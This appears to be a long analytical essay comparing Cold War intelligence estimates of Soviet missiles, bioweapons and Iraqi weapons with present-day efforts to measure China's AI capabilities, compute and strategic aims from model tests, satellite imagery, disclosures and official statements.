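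According to Garthoff, analysts believed that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would lead only to some unnecessary insurance. They almost never considered that Soviet programs might be partly a reaction to American ones. If Washington builds missiles to close an imaginary gap and Moscow builds more in response, the original overestimate may later look correct. The Air Force had forecast 1,450 Soviet ICBMs for 1966, and the Soviet Union reached that number in 1971. Nobody can say how many of those missiles were a response to the American buildup, but some very likely were.

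### Team B

Critics of the CIA had a legitimate complaint that its forecasts in the 1960s were too low. In 1975 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed that outsiders write a competing estimate from the same secret evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976. Three panels took part, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes.

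Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), begins by strongly criticizing the Estimates. American satellites and listening posts collected excellent evidence about Soviet weapons but very little about Soviet purposes, so the agencies had written more about each new missile than about why the Soviet Union wanted such a large force. But nobody can interpret a weapon without some idea of what it is for. Team B argued that analysts who avoid discussing a rival's purposes end up assuming that the rival thinks as they do, an error called mirror-imaging. This is a good objection to the old military rule of reporting only capabilities, and the forecasts of the 1960s illustrate the problem well.

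Team B did much worse when it assessed Soviet intentions itself. Its organizers had deliberately chosen people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did, and had given them at most twelve weeks. The team relied heavily on Soviet military doctrine and Russian history. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and that within ten years they might feel strong enough to challenge vital Western interests by force.

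These beliefs shaped how Team B interpreted the weapons. One dispute concerned the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber that might have been able to reach the United States if it refueled in the air. Team B acknowledged that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, rarely practiced refueling, and based the bombers in the wrong places for attacking America, all of which was evidence that they meant to use the plane closer to home. But Team B argued that it could also be meant for attacking the United States, partly because they expected the Soviets to have about 500 by 1984, which seemed too many for Europe and China alone. The actual number was 235, and the Soviets used them for missions closer to home.

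Team B's reasoning about submarines was stranger. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on ways to find American missile submarines without using sound, and the agencies had seen no working system. Team B found the absence of one "difficult to understand" after so much effort and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed some in secret. But a failed search is evidence against a hidden system, just as it is evidence against a hidden plan of attack. Good concealment can make that evidence very weak, but it can't make the failure a reason for more suspicion. For example, if there was a 20% chance that the system existed, and American intelligence would detect an existing system only 10% of the time, finding nothing should have lowered the chance that it existed to about 18%.

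Team B had a stronger case when it objected to the agencies' near-certainty that Soviet researchers would fail for the next ten years. It was right that the researchers had some chance of success, but that is a much weaker claim than its suggestion of a hidden system.

Team B also inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet programs. Its report said that the "scope and vigor" of Soviet strategic programs left little reasonable doubt that Moscow wanted as much superiority as it could get. This made the argument circular, because Team B used Soviet ambition to argue that uncertain programs were larger or more advanced than they looked, and then used the size of the programs to prove the ambition. Garthoff tests the second step by comparing the Soviet buildup with an earlier American one. The Soviet Union added 1,050 missiles and bombers to its strategic force from 1968 to 1972. The United States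 had added 1,060 from 1963 to 1967, and Team B did not regard that buildup as proof of a plan for world domination. By Glaser's standard, the Soviet buildup was weak evidence of greed.

Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the Estimate proved wrong. Team B overestimated the accuracy of the newest Soviet ICBMs and expected a mobile system for shooting down missiles that never appeared. It also said that the civilian economy put no limit on the Soviet buildup, but Soviet leaders had just slowed their military spending and would not speed it up again for nine years. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst of the Soviet Union, is hardly a neutral judge, but anyone can check these errors.

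Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and with exposing faults, including mirror-imaging, that persist in American assessments. Garthoff thinks its direct effect on the Estimates was small. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) takes no position on who was right about the Soviet Union. The committee thought the choice of members had predetermined Team B's conclusions, and it found the official Estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful".

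Both criticisms seem right. Team B showed that the agencies were making assumptions about intentions without admitting it, but the assumptions Team B made openly were worse. The committee suggested requiring Estimates to include their assumptions, evidence and reasoning, so that readers could at least see which numbers depended on a guess about what Moscow wanted.

### Biological weapons after the 1972 treaty

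While Team B was overestimating Soviet missile defenses, most Western observers were underestimating a secret Soviet biological weapons program. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but gave nobody the right to inspect a suspicious laboratory. President Richard Nixon had renounced such weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then expanded its program, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian developer of vaccines and medicines.

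The treaty defines what it bans partly by purpose. Countries may keep dangerous germs in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification, such as vaccine research. The same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a bomb, so a photograph of the factory proves little on its own. Analysts therefore needed a view of Soviet intentions before they could say whether there were any germ weapons to count, whereas with ICBMs they could in principle count first and consider intentions afterwards.

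American agencies saw buildings in the Soviet Union in the 1970s that they suspected were used for biological weapons, but they could not be sure what went on inside. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and in 1984 President Reagan formally accused Moscow of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government on biological weapons, thought for years that the meat story was plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed he took a team to Sverdlovsk, and in 1994 they reported in *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. By then Russian President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

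Even people who suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program did not know how big it was. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an effort much larger than Western governments had realized. They eventually learned that the program had employed tens of thousands of people.

The error in this case began with a misjudgment of Soviet intentions. Western governments had decided that germ weapons were not worth having, which made it easy to assume that Moscow agreed. Moscow's signature on a treaty without inspections was weak evidence of its intentions.

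Suspicion could also mislead. An official who always believed the worst about Moscow and germ weapons would have been right about Sverdlovsk but probably wrong about the "yellow rain" that refugees described in Southeast Asia. In 1981 Alexander Haig, Reagan's secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons for attacks there. Meselson and other scientists later found that samples of the yellow rain consisted largely of bee droppings full of pollen.

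Soviet officials worried about a hidden American biological weapons program that did not exist. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. They assumed that the Americans had hidden their program better, and this imagined program helped to justify the real Soviet one. Alibek changed his mind only when he toured the former American sites in December 1991 and saw that they could not be making weapons. Like the Air Force in 1960, Soviet officials had reasoned in a circle, inferring hidden laboratories from their belief in American hostility and then treating those laboratories as evidence of it.

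### The 2002 Estimate on Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than American agencies had thought. The agencies did not want to be fooled again. Inspectors left in 1998, and for the next four years the agencies had very few sources inside Iraq.

In October 2002, US intelligence analysts produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programs in about three weeks. They judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, including at least 100 tons of chemical agents and possibly 500. Most also thought that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and could have a bomb within the decade. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program.

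After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Iraq Survey Group, a team of American, British and Australian specialists, found no weapons stockpiles. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear program since then. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to make such weapons again once sanctions ended, and that he liked to keep Iran unsure of what he had. The intelligence agencies had judged his long-term aims roughly correctly but were wrong about which weapons he had.

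In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee found that most of the Estimate's main judgments overstated the evidence or lacked support. The committee also criticized "layering", in which analysts based new judgments on old ones without passing on the doubts about them. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. The analysts attributed missing evidence to Iraqi concealment, the same mistake Team B had made about submarines.

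The best example of circular reasoning involved aluminum tubes that Iraq tried to buy in 2001. They could have been parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium for bombs, or bodies for small artillery rockets. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew the most about centrifuges, thought rockets were more likely, and the tubes did turn out to be for rockets. Most of the agencies preferred the centrifuge explanation because they expected Iraq to restart its nuclear program. The Estimate then called the attempted purchases part of the "compelling evidence" that the program had restarted.

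Satellite photographs misled analysts in a subtler way. In 2002 they saw more and more tanker trucks of a type they associated with chemical weapons, and concluded that Iraq was moving or producing more of these weapons. The Silberman-Robb commission pointed out that the United States had also begun photographing the suspected sites more often. A satellite that takes twice as many pictures of a road will record about twice as many trucks, even if the traffic hasn't changed.

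Saddam made the error easier to make by secretly destroying his weapons in 1991 and keeping poor records. Disarming was a sacrifice, but he got no credit for it because nobody saw him do it. UN inspectors returned in late 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding any stockpiles. That should have lowered the agencies' estimates considerably, because the inspectors went to many of the places the agencies thought most suspicious.

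Political pressure may also have influenced the analysts. Both inquiries reported finding no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgments, although several Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed. Even without pressure, the agencies would probably have produced much the same Estimate, because they assumed that Saddam would never disarm.

### What collection corrected

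These four episodes are a biased sample because they are famous for their failures. Governments set up inquiries when an estimate goes badly wrong and seldom when one turns out to be right, so nobody can use these cases to estimate how often analysts misjudge hidden programs. The sample also misses some failures, because it leaves out programs that nobody has discovered.

Garthoff's account also includes many successes. In March 1963, the agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would stop at 700 to 750 launchers for its shorter-range missiles, and it stopped at 709. New intelligence also corrected some large mistakes. In the mid-1950s, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to build 700 to 800 heavy bombers. By 1958, the CIA had shown that this "bomber gap" was exaggerated by studying U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet aircraft factories. The Soviet Union never had more than 150 such bombers,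 plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

The most valuable correction came in Cuba in 1962. US intelligence agencies had agreed unanimously that the Soviet Union would probably not put missiles there, seriously misjudging Soviet intentions. But the United States kept flying U-2s over the island, and they photographed the missile sites before the Soviets had finished them, so Kennedy could learn what was there without understanding Khrushchev's motives.

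Photography worked in these cases because bombers, missile sites and launchers are large and stand outdoors. Photographs could not have shown what biological weapons Biopreparat was making inside its buildings, and Western governments learned the scale of that program only when one of its directors defected and described it.

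## How much of a rival's AI capability outsiders can measure

AI data centers are at least as easy to photograph as missile launchers, and anyone can download many of the models Chinese companies produce. An American analyst of China's AI program therefore has better evidence than the CIA had about Soviet missiles in 1957. But this evidence covers only what China has released or can't easily hide.

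### Released models

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model on private computers, test it for as long as they like and retrain it to remove its refusals. The nearest Cold War equivalent was the MiG-25 that a Soviet pilot flew to Japan when he defected in 1976. American officials had feared the fighter, but engineers took it apart and found it less impressive than they had expected.

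Most published US government testing of AI models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the newest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (CAISI, 2026). It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed, but it trailed the leading American models by about eight months overall, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

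In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on July 16. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyberattack skills. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing code that exploits software flaws. It did better than GLM-5.2, the strongest openly available model at such work a month earlier, but worse than the leading American models. The two institutes used a limited set of benchmarks and called their findings preliminary.

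A model's test score is closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what the model can do. Another team might get more out of the same model by giving it better tools or more time, and a foreign military would have months to try. The abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure, even in public models, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

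The agency doing the testing may also have an interest in the result. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST, its parent agency, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". The Commerce Department promotes American AI, so it has reason to want Chinese models to look weak, just as the Air Force in 1960 had reason to want estimates of Soviet missiles to be high. But anyone who doubts CAISI's results can download the same model and test it, which outsiders could not do with the Air Force's missile estimates.

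Few people in government seem to be measuring rivals' AI capabilities, at least in public. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complains of an "analytical vacuum" in American and allied policy on Chinese AI. He partly blames Western researchers' fixation on American models. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months after the companies released the models and its own analysts finished their work.

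The government may know more than it publishes, though Remler thinks it also needs a new classified testing program. CAISI has become faster since he wrote. It published preliminary findings on Kimi K3 within eleven days of the model's release, which is still much longer than the 72 hours he recommends.

Remler also objects to measuring Chinese models mainly by how far behind they are. A model that can carry out a cyberattack on its own is dangerous even if an American model could do it better. Washington can use an eight-month lag to estimate when a Chinese model will be able to do what an American one does now. This helps in planning defenses, but the lag doesn't make them unnecessary.

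### Data centers

In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, based the estimate on the cooling equipment visible in satellite photographs they bought. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units indicate how much power the machines inside can draw. The estimate for four buildings was 286 megawatts. It excluded a group of nearly identical buildings because they had too few cooling towers for AI servers, which use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary servers.

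Three of the four buildings seemed to be in use. One photograph showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower, and in another the fans had colored "ghosts", which meant they were turning.

A photograph of a roof doesn't show which chips are underneath it, so Cottier and Bye used estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. They put the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000.

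Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's estimated capacity. Even at the top of its estimated range, Horinger would have only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. So the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the answer to the question policymakers care about most, which is who has the bigger machines.

Outsiders could miss a large secret in China's chip supply and still be only modestly wrong about how Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. One of the main limits is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as it gets from all its suppliers in China, it would produce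 only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

But Chinese companies also use chips outside China, which photographs of Inner Mongolia can't show. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying a report in the *South China Morning Post*, these companies will have remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign data centers in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is twelve times Horinger's capacity and exceeds that of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March, about 690,000 H100-equivalents. The US government may still find rented chips easier to track than chips in China, because cloud companies know the name on each account, even if it isn't always the real customer's.

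Measuring a rival's computing capacity also reveals little about how the rival uses it. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The chips at Horinger produce heat whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so analysts can't tell from satellite data which they are doing.

### Better methods

Until recently, outsiders often estimated a model's capability from the computing power used to train it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, found that training compute for the most notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. It attributed much of AI's progress to ever larger supercomputers.

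In December 2026, Anthropic published figures that make estimating a rival's AI capability from its training compute look much less reliable. Most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the models took to train. He attributed many of the recent gains to better algorithms. If he is right, outsiders could easily make the same mistake about a Chinese company.

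An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If all of Horinger's working chips trained a single model at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 36 days. Horinger, which has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, could therefore have trained most of the year's Claude models if its users had Anthropic's methods and could get that many Huawei chips to work together.

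In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous writer on the forum LessWrong called this "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the most powerful ones may have needed more. The final training run also accounts for only part of the computing power used, since researchers need a great deal more for experiments to find better methods. IT之家 reports that McCandlish still considers computing power an important foundation of AI research and development. A country with few chips is at a disadvantage, but its rivals can't measure that disadvantage from satellite photographs.

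Uncertainty about a rival's methods can easily be greater than uncertainty about its chips. Suppose an analyst knows the rival's chip supply to within a factor of two either way, and the efficiency of its methods to within a factor of three either way. The highest estimate of what the rival can train is then 36 times the lowest. Knowing the chip supply exactly would reduce that to 9 times.

OpenAI has published a more direct measure of progress in methods, called pretraining loss. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until about February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI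 didn't publish the figures until November 22, so for about nine months foreign governments could have learned of the change only from spies or by guessing from the models OpenAI released.

Even with those figures, a foreign analyst would not know how capable OpenAI's models were. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. In 2026, improvement in OpenAI's capability scores sped up much less than improvement in its loss, for reasons researchers still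 dispute.

METR has had closer access to a frontier laboratory than any other outside group. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, staffing figures and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain why. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI. But its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the team analyzed the tests.

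METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Much of that evidence could support several interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it. Secrecy is therefore only part of what makes a rival's capability hard to measure. Since Anthropic itself doesn't know precisely how fast it was moving, a spy who copied every document METR saw wouldn't know either.

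### Models and discoveries kept in-house

The charts Anthropic published in December 2026 include three models it has not released, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Within hours, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 published a detailed account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which described loss curves as among the laboratories' most sensitive secrets. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing OpenAI's figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thought that shared safety standards justified doing so.

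The Chinese government learned about these models because two American companies chose to disclose them. To learn about unreleased Chinese models, the US government would need a Chinese laboratory to disclose them or a spy inside one. Until then, its estimates of the gap between the two countries compare only released models. Suppose the best unreleased American models are three months ahead of the released ones, while the best unreleased Chinese models are zero to six months ahead of theirs. An eight-month American lead in released models could then be a lead of five to eleven months when the best models are compared.

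Outsiders sometimes know that a rival has a capability without knowing what it consists of. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, released in early December 2026, said the companies had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in encryption. They had told the US government about the weaknesses and said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to The New York Times, the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had asked both companies to pause such research.

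A few days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on codes designed to resist quantum computers. The Record reported in December that, according to Britain's cybersecurity agency, the restricted discoveries were separate and concerned cryptography already in use. Foreign governments can check the published work, but they know only that the restricted work exists, that it worried American officials enough for them to urge a faster switch to new codes, and that the US government has at least some of the details. A foreign ministry can hardly estimate the probability that its old messages are still safe. American officials likewise can't tell whether a Chinese model has found the same weaknesses.

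### Borrowed skill

A model's score doesn't show how its developer achieved it. Chinese companies may have trained some of their models partly by distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one. This matters for forecasts because a laboratory that reached a given level through its own research can probably keep improving if it loses access to American models. One that relied largely on distillation may stall, and would find it hard to take the lead by copying stronger models.

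On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article from November 2026, reports that Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere use it and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

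The dispute that matters for measuring capability is how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each answer suits the people who gave it, and neither includes a number.

New restrictions may soon provide better evidence of whether Chinese developers have depended on American help. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, wrote that in November Washington and the American laboratories moved to cut off smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, all at the same time. He put the American lead at 3 to 6 months before the restrictions and 9 months now. If the gap keeps growing, Chinese developers probably did depend on American help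 in some form. But because the restrictions came together, nobody will be able to tell how much of the change came from losing the chips and how much from losing the model outputs used for distillation.

### Spies and leaks

Training methods are probably easier to steal than to detect in photographs, because an engineer can remember the main ideas and pass them on. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet defector, told the West about the biological weapons program Biopreparat in much the same way.

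The public record on espionage against AI laboratories is thin and mostly concerns theft of technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while working with two Chinese companies. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. Thieves also learn from stolen plans how advanced the victim is, so cases like these probably improved somebody's estimates.

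Leaks can also help outsiders assess a rival's AI capability. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently discussed the company's computing resources and the quality of Huawei's hardware. It checks his remarks against technical papers and supply-chain data. This is sensible because a company leader may exaggerate in private as well as in public.

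American and Chinese intelligence agencies keep secret what they know about each other's unreleased models. Either side may know much more than the public evidence suggests, but Western agencies went more than a decade without learning the size of the Soviet biological weapons program, which is a reason not to assume so.

### How quickly estimates go stale

| What an outsider wants to know | Best public evidence | How good it is |
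|---|---|---|
| What a released model can do | Direct testing | Good, but gives a minimum |
| Capacity of a large data center | Satellite photographs and chip sales | Within a factor of about two |
| A country's chip production | Sales and memory supply | Good enough to show a large gap |
| Where a developer rents chips | Cloud companies' records, press reports | Patchy |
| Training methods | Voluntary disclosures and leaks | Poor |
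| Unreleased models | Voluntary disclosures and leaks | Poor |

Estimates of hardware stay accurate longest because new chip factories take years to build. Epoch AI can therefore reasonably predict that Horinger will stay far behind Colossus until at least 2028. Estimates of individual sites go out of date faster. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a 14-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about four.

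Tests of models can go out of date within weeks. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released exactly a month later, outperformed it on cyberattack tasks. This pace makes Remler's complaint about late publication more serious, because an assessment that takes three months to appear may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

Automated AI research would make estimates of a rival's capability go out of date even sooner, especially those that are already poor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee that work and how they divide their computing power. These are the figures a rival government would most want, so laboratories and their governments have a reason to hesitate before publishing them.

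## How Washington and Beijing read each other's aims in AI

Each year the US intelligence agencies publish an Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified report to Congress on the dangers they expect in the near future. In March 2026 the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) used it to describe China as America's strongest competitor in AI and to state that China "aims to displace the US as the global AI leader by 2030". Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* reported nearly the same aim from the 2025 edition. These are the main statements about Chinese AI in the two reports, sorted by kind:

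| Year | What the agencies wrote | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chinese firms already lead in image recognition and mass surveillance | Capability |
| 2025 | China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the US by 2030 | Intention |
| 2025 | The Chinese military "probably" plans to use language models for deception and cyberattacks | Intention |
| 2026 | China is the most capable competitor | Capability |
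| 2026 | China has many skilled people, large datasets and government funding | Capability |
| 2026 | China aims to displace the US by 2030 | Intention |
| 2026 | China is trying to depend less on the US for chips and AI | Intention |

Only the claim about language models concerns something China would do to another country with its AI. The aim of leading by 2030 is an intention to acquire a capability. It shows Americans how strong China hopes to be but not why, since a country might want the best AI to attack its neighbors, to get rich or to avoid taking orders from whoever has it.

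The 2030 date matches China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, published in July 2017. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) summarizes the plan's goal as becoming "a global leader" in AI. The Chinese wording can mean either the world's main center of AI innovation or one of its major centers. Only the first would require China to overtake the United States. The agencies' reading is reasonable, but in 2026 they dropped the "almost certainly" that had marked it as a judgment.

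The agencies write that America's lead is "driving other global powers to build competitive AI ecosystems of their own" just before they name China's aim. This suggests China is at least partly reacting to the United States, while "aims to displace" suggests ambition. The two motives are compatible but warrant different policies. In the chapter on space, the agencies warn that better American satellites will create a security dilemma for competitors, but they don't make the same point about American AI.

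### What American leaders cite

American leaders talk much more about who is ahead than about what China wants. Brookings' June 2026 podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* opens with several examples. President Donald Trump said, "We are leading China by a lot." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put China second and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race". In these remarks, all three men talk about relative capability, and none gives a reason to think that China is racing or says what it would do if it won.

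The podcast's host, Ryan Hass, said the administration often uses the idea of a race to explain why it wants more energy production and less regulation of AI companies. One of his guests, R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, called the race partly "a rationalization of policy" on the American side. He thought the idea had deeper roots in China. If he is right about Washington, these speeches are poor evidence even of what American officials believe about Beijing.

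In public, Trump's evidence about Chinese leader Xi Jinping comes from their personal relationship. When Xi visited the White House on September 24, 2026, Trump called it a "truly great friendship", according to *'Let's race, not wrestle'* (2026). The visit did little to settle the disputes that AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) had listed a week earlier: access to advanced chips, accusations that Chinese companies copy American technology, and regulation. But the two leaders did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xi could adopt his host's favorite word without committing to anything, so the wording is weak evidence of what he is after, though an analyst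 could read it as an admission.

Eight weeks later, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on making it safe, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may be worried about AI, but a country that is behind also benefits from rules that slow the leader, so China might have made the same appeal even if it cared nothing for safety.

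Some Americans outside government infer China's aims from their own. Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a Washington think tank on technology competition, said whoever is first in AI will set the rules for everyone else. In remarks published by AFCEA, a military communications association, he added that "in the Chinese mindset, this is a zero-sum game as well", because he doubted China would accept second place. He may be right about China, but his reasoning is what Team B called mirror-imaging.

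### Does Beijing want superintelligence?

The agencies' 2026 chapter on AI does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. Outside analysts disagree about whether Beijing is trying to build either one, and they mostly rely on the same public documents.

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, concludes in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that Beijing is pursuing scientific breakthroughs and wide deployment together, and that each helps the other. His account starts with China's 2017 AI plan, which listed general AI models among its research topics. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that scientists should venture into AI's "uncharted zones". In 2020 the Beijing city government and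 the science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. The city followed in 2023 with measures that included exploring "new paths toward AGI", and other regions held competitions with subsidies for the winners. In August 2025 the central government issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The institute is solid evidence because the state paid for it. Other parts of the argument depend on what Johnson thinks officials meant. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018, and he calls Xi's April 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI.

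Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow who appeared on the same podcast as Edelman, said that Chinese leaders are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". He meant that they expect AI to transform the economy but are not fixated on matching human intelligence. The leaders want AI used in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Rendall and colleagues add that they see none of the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race, and that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They limit this to what China does "in public", which is necessary because a hidden program would look the same from outside until someone found it.

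Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, thinks that people linked to the United States have created almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from subsidies and light regulation if Washington believed the story. Their interest is a good reason to check the story, though it could still be true.

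In March 2026 China adopted a new Five-Year Plan, its main statement of national priorities. In it, China promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in the LessWrong post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. If so, the national plans Johnson relied on in 2025 hadn't used the term, though Beijing then moved in the direction he had described.

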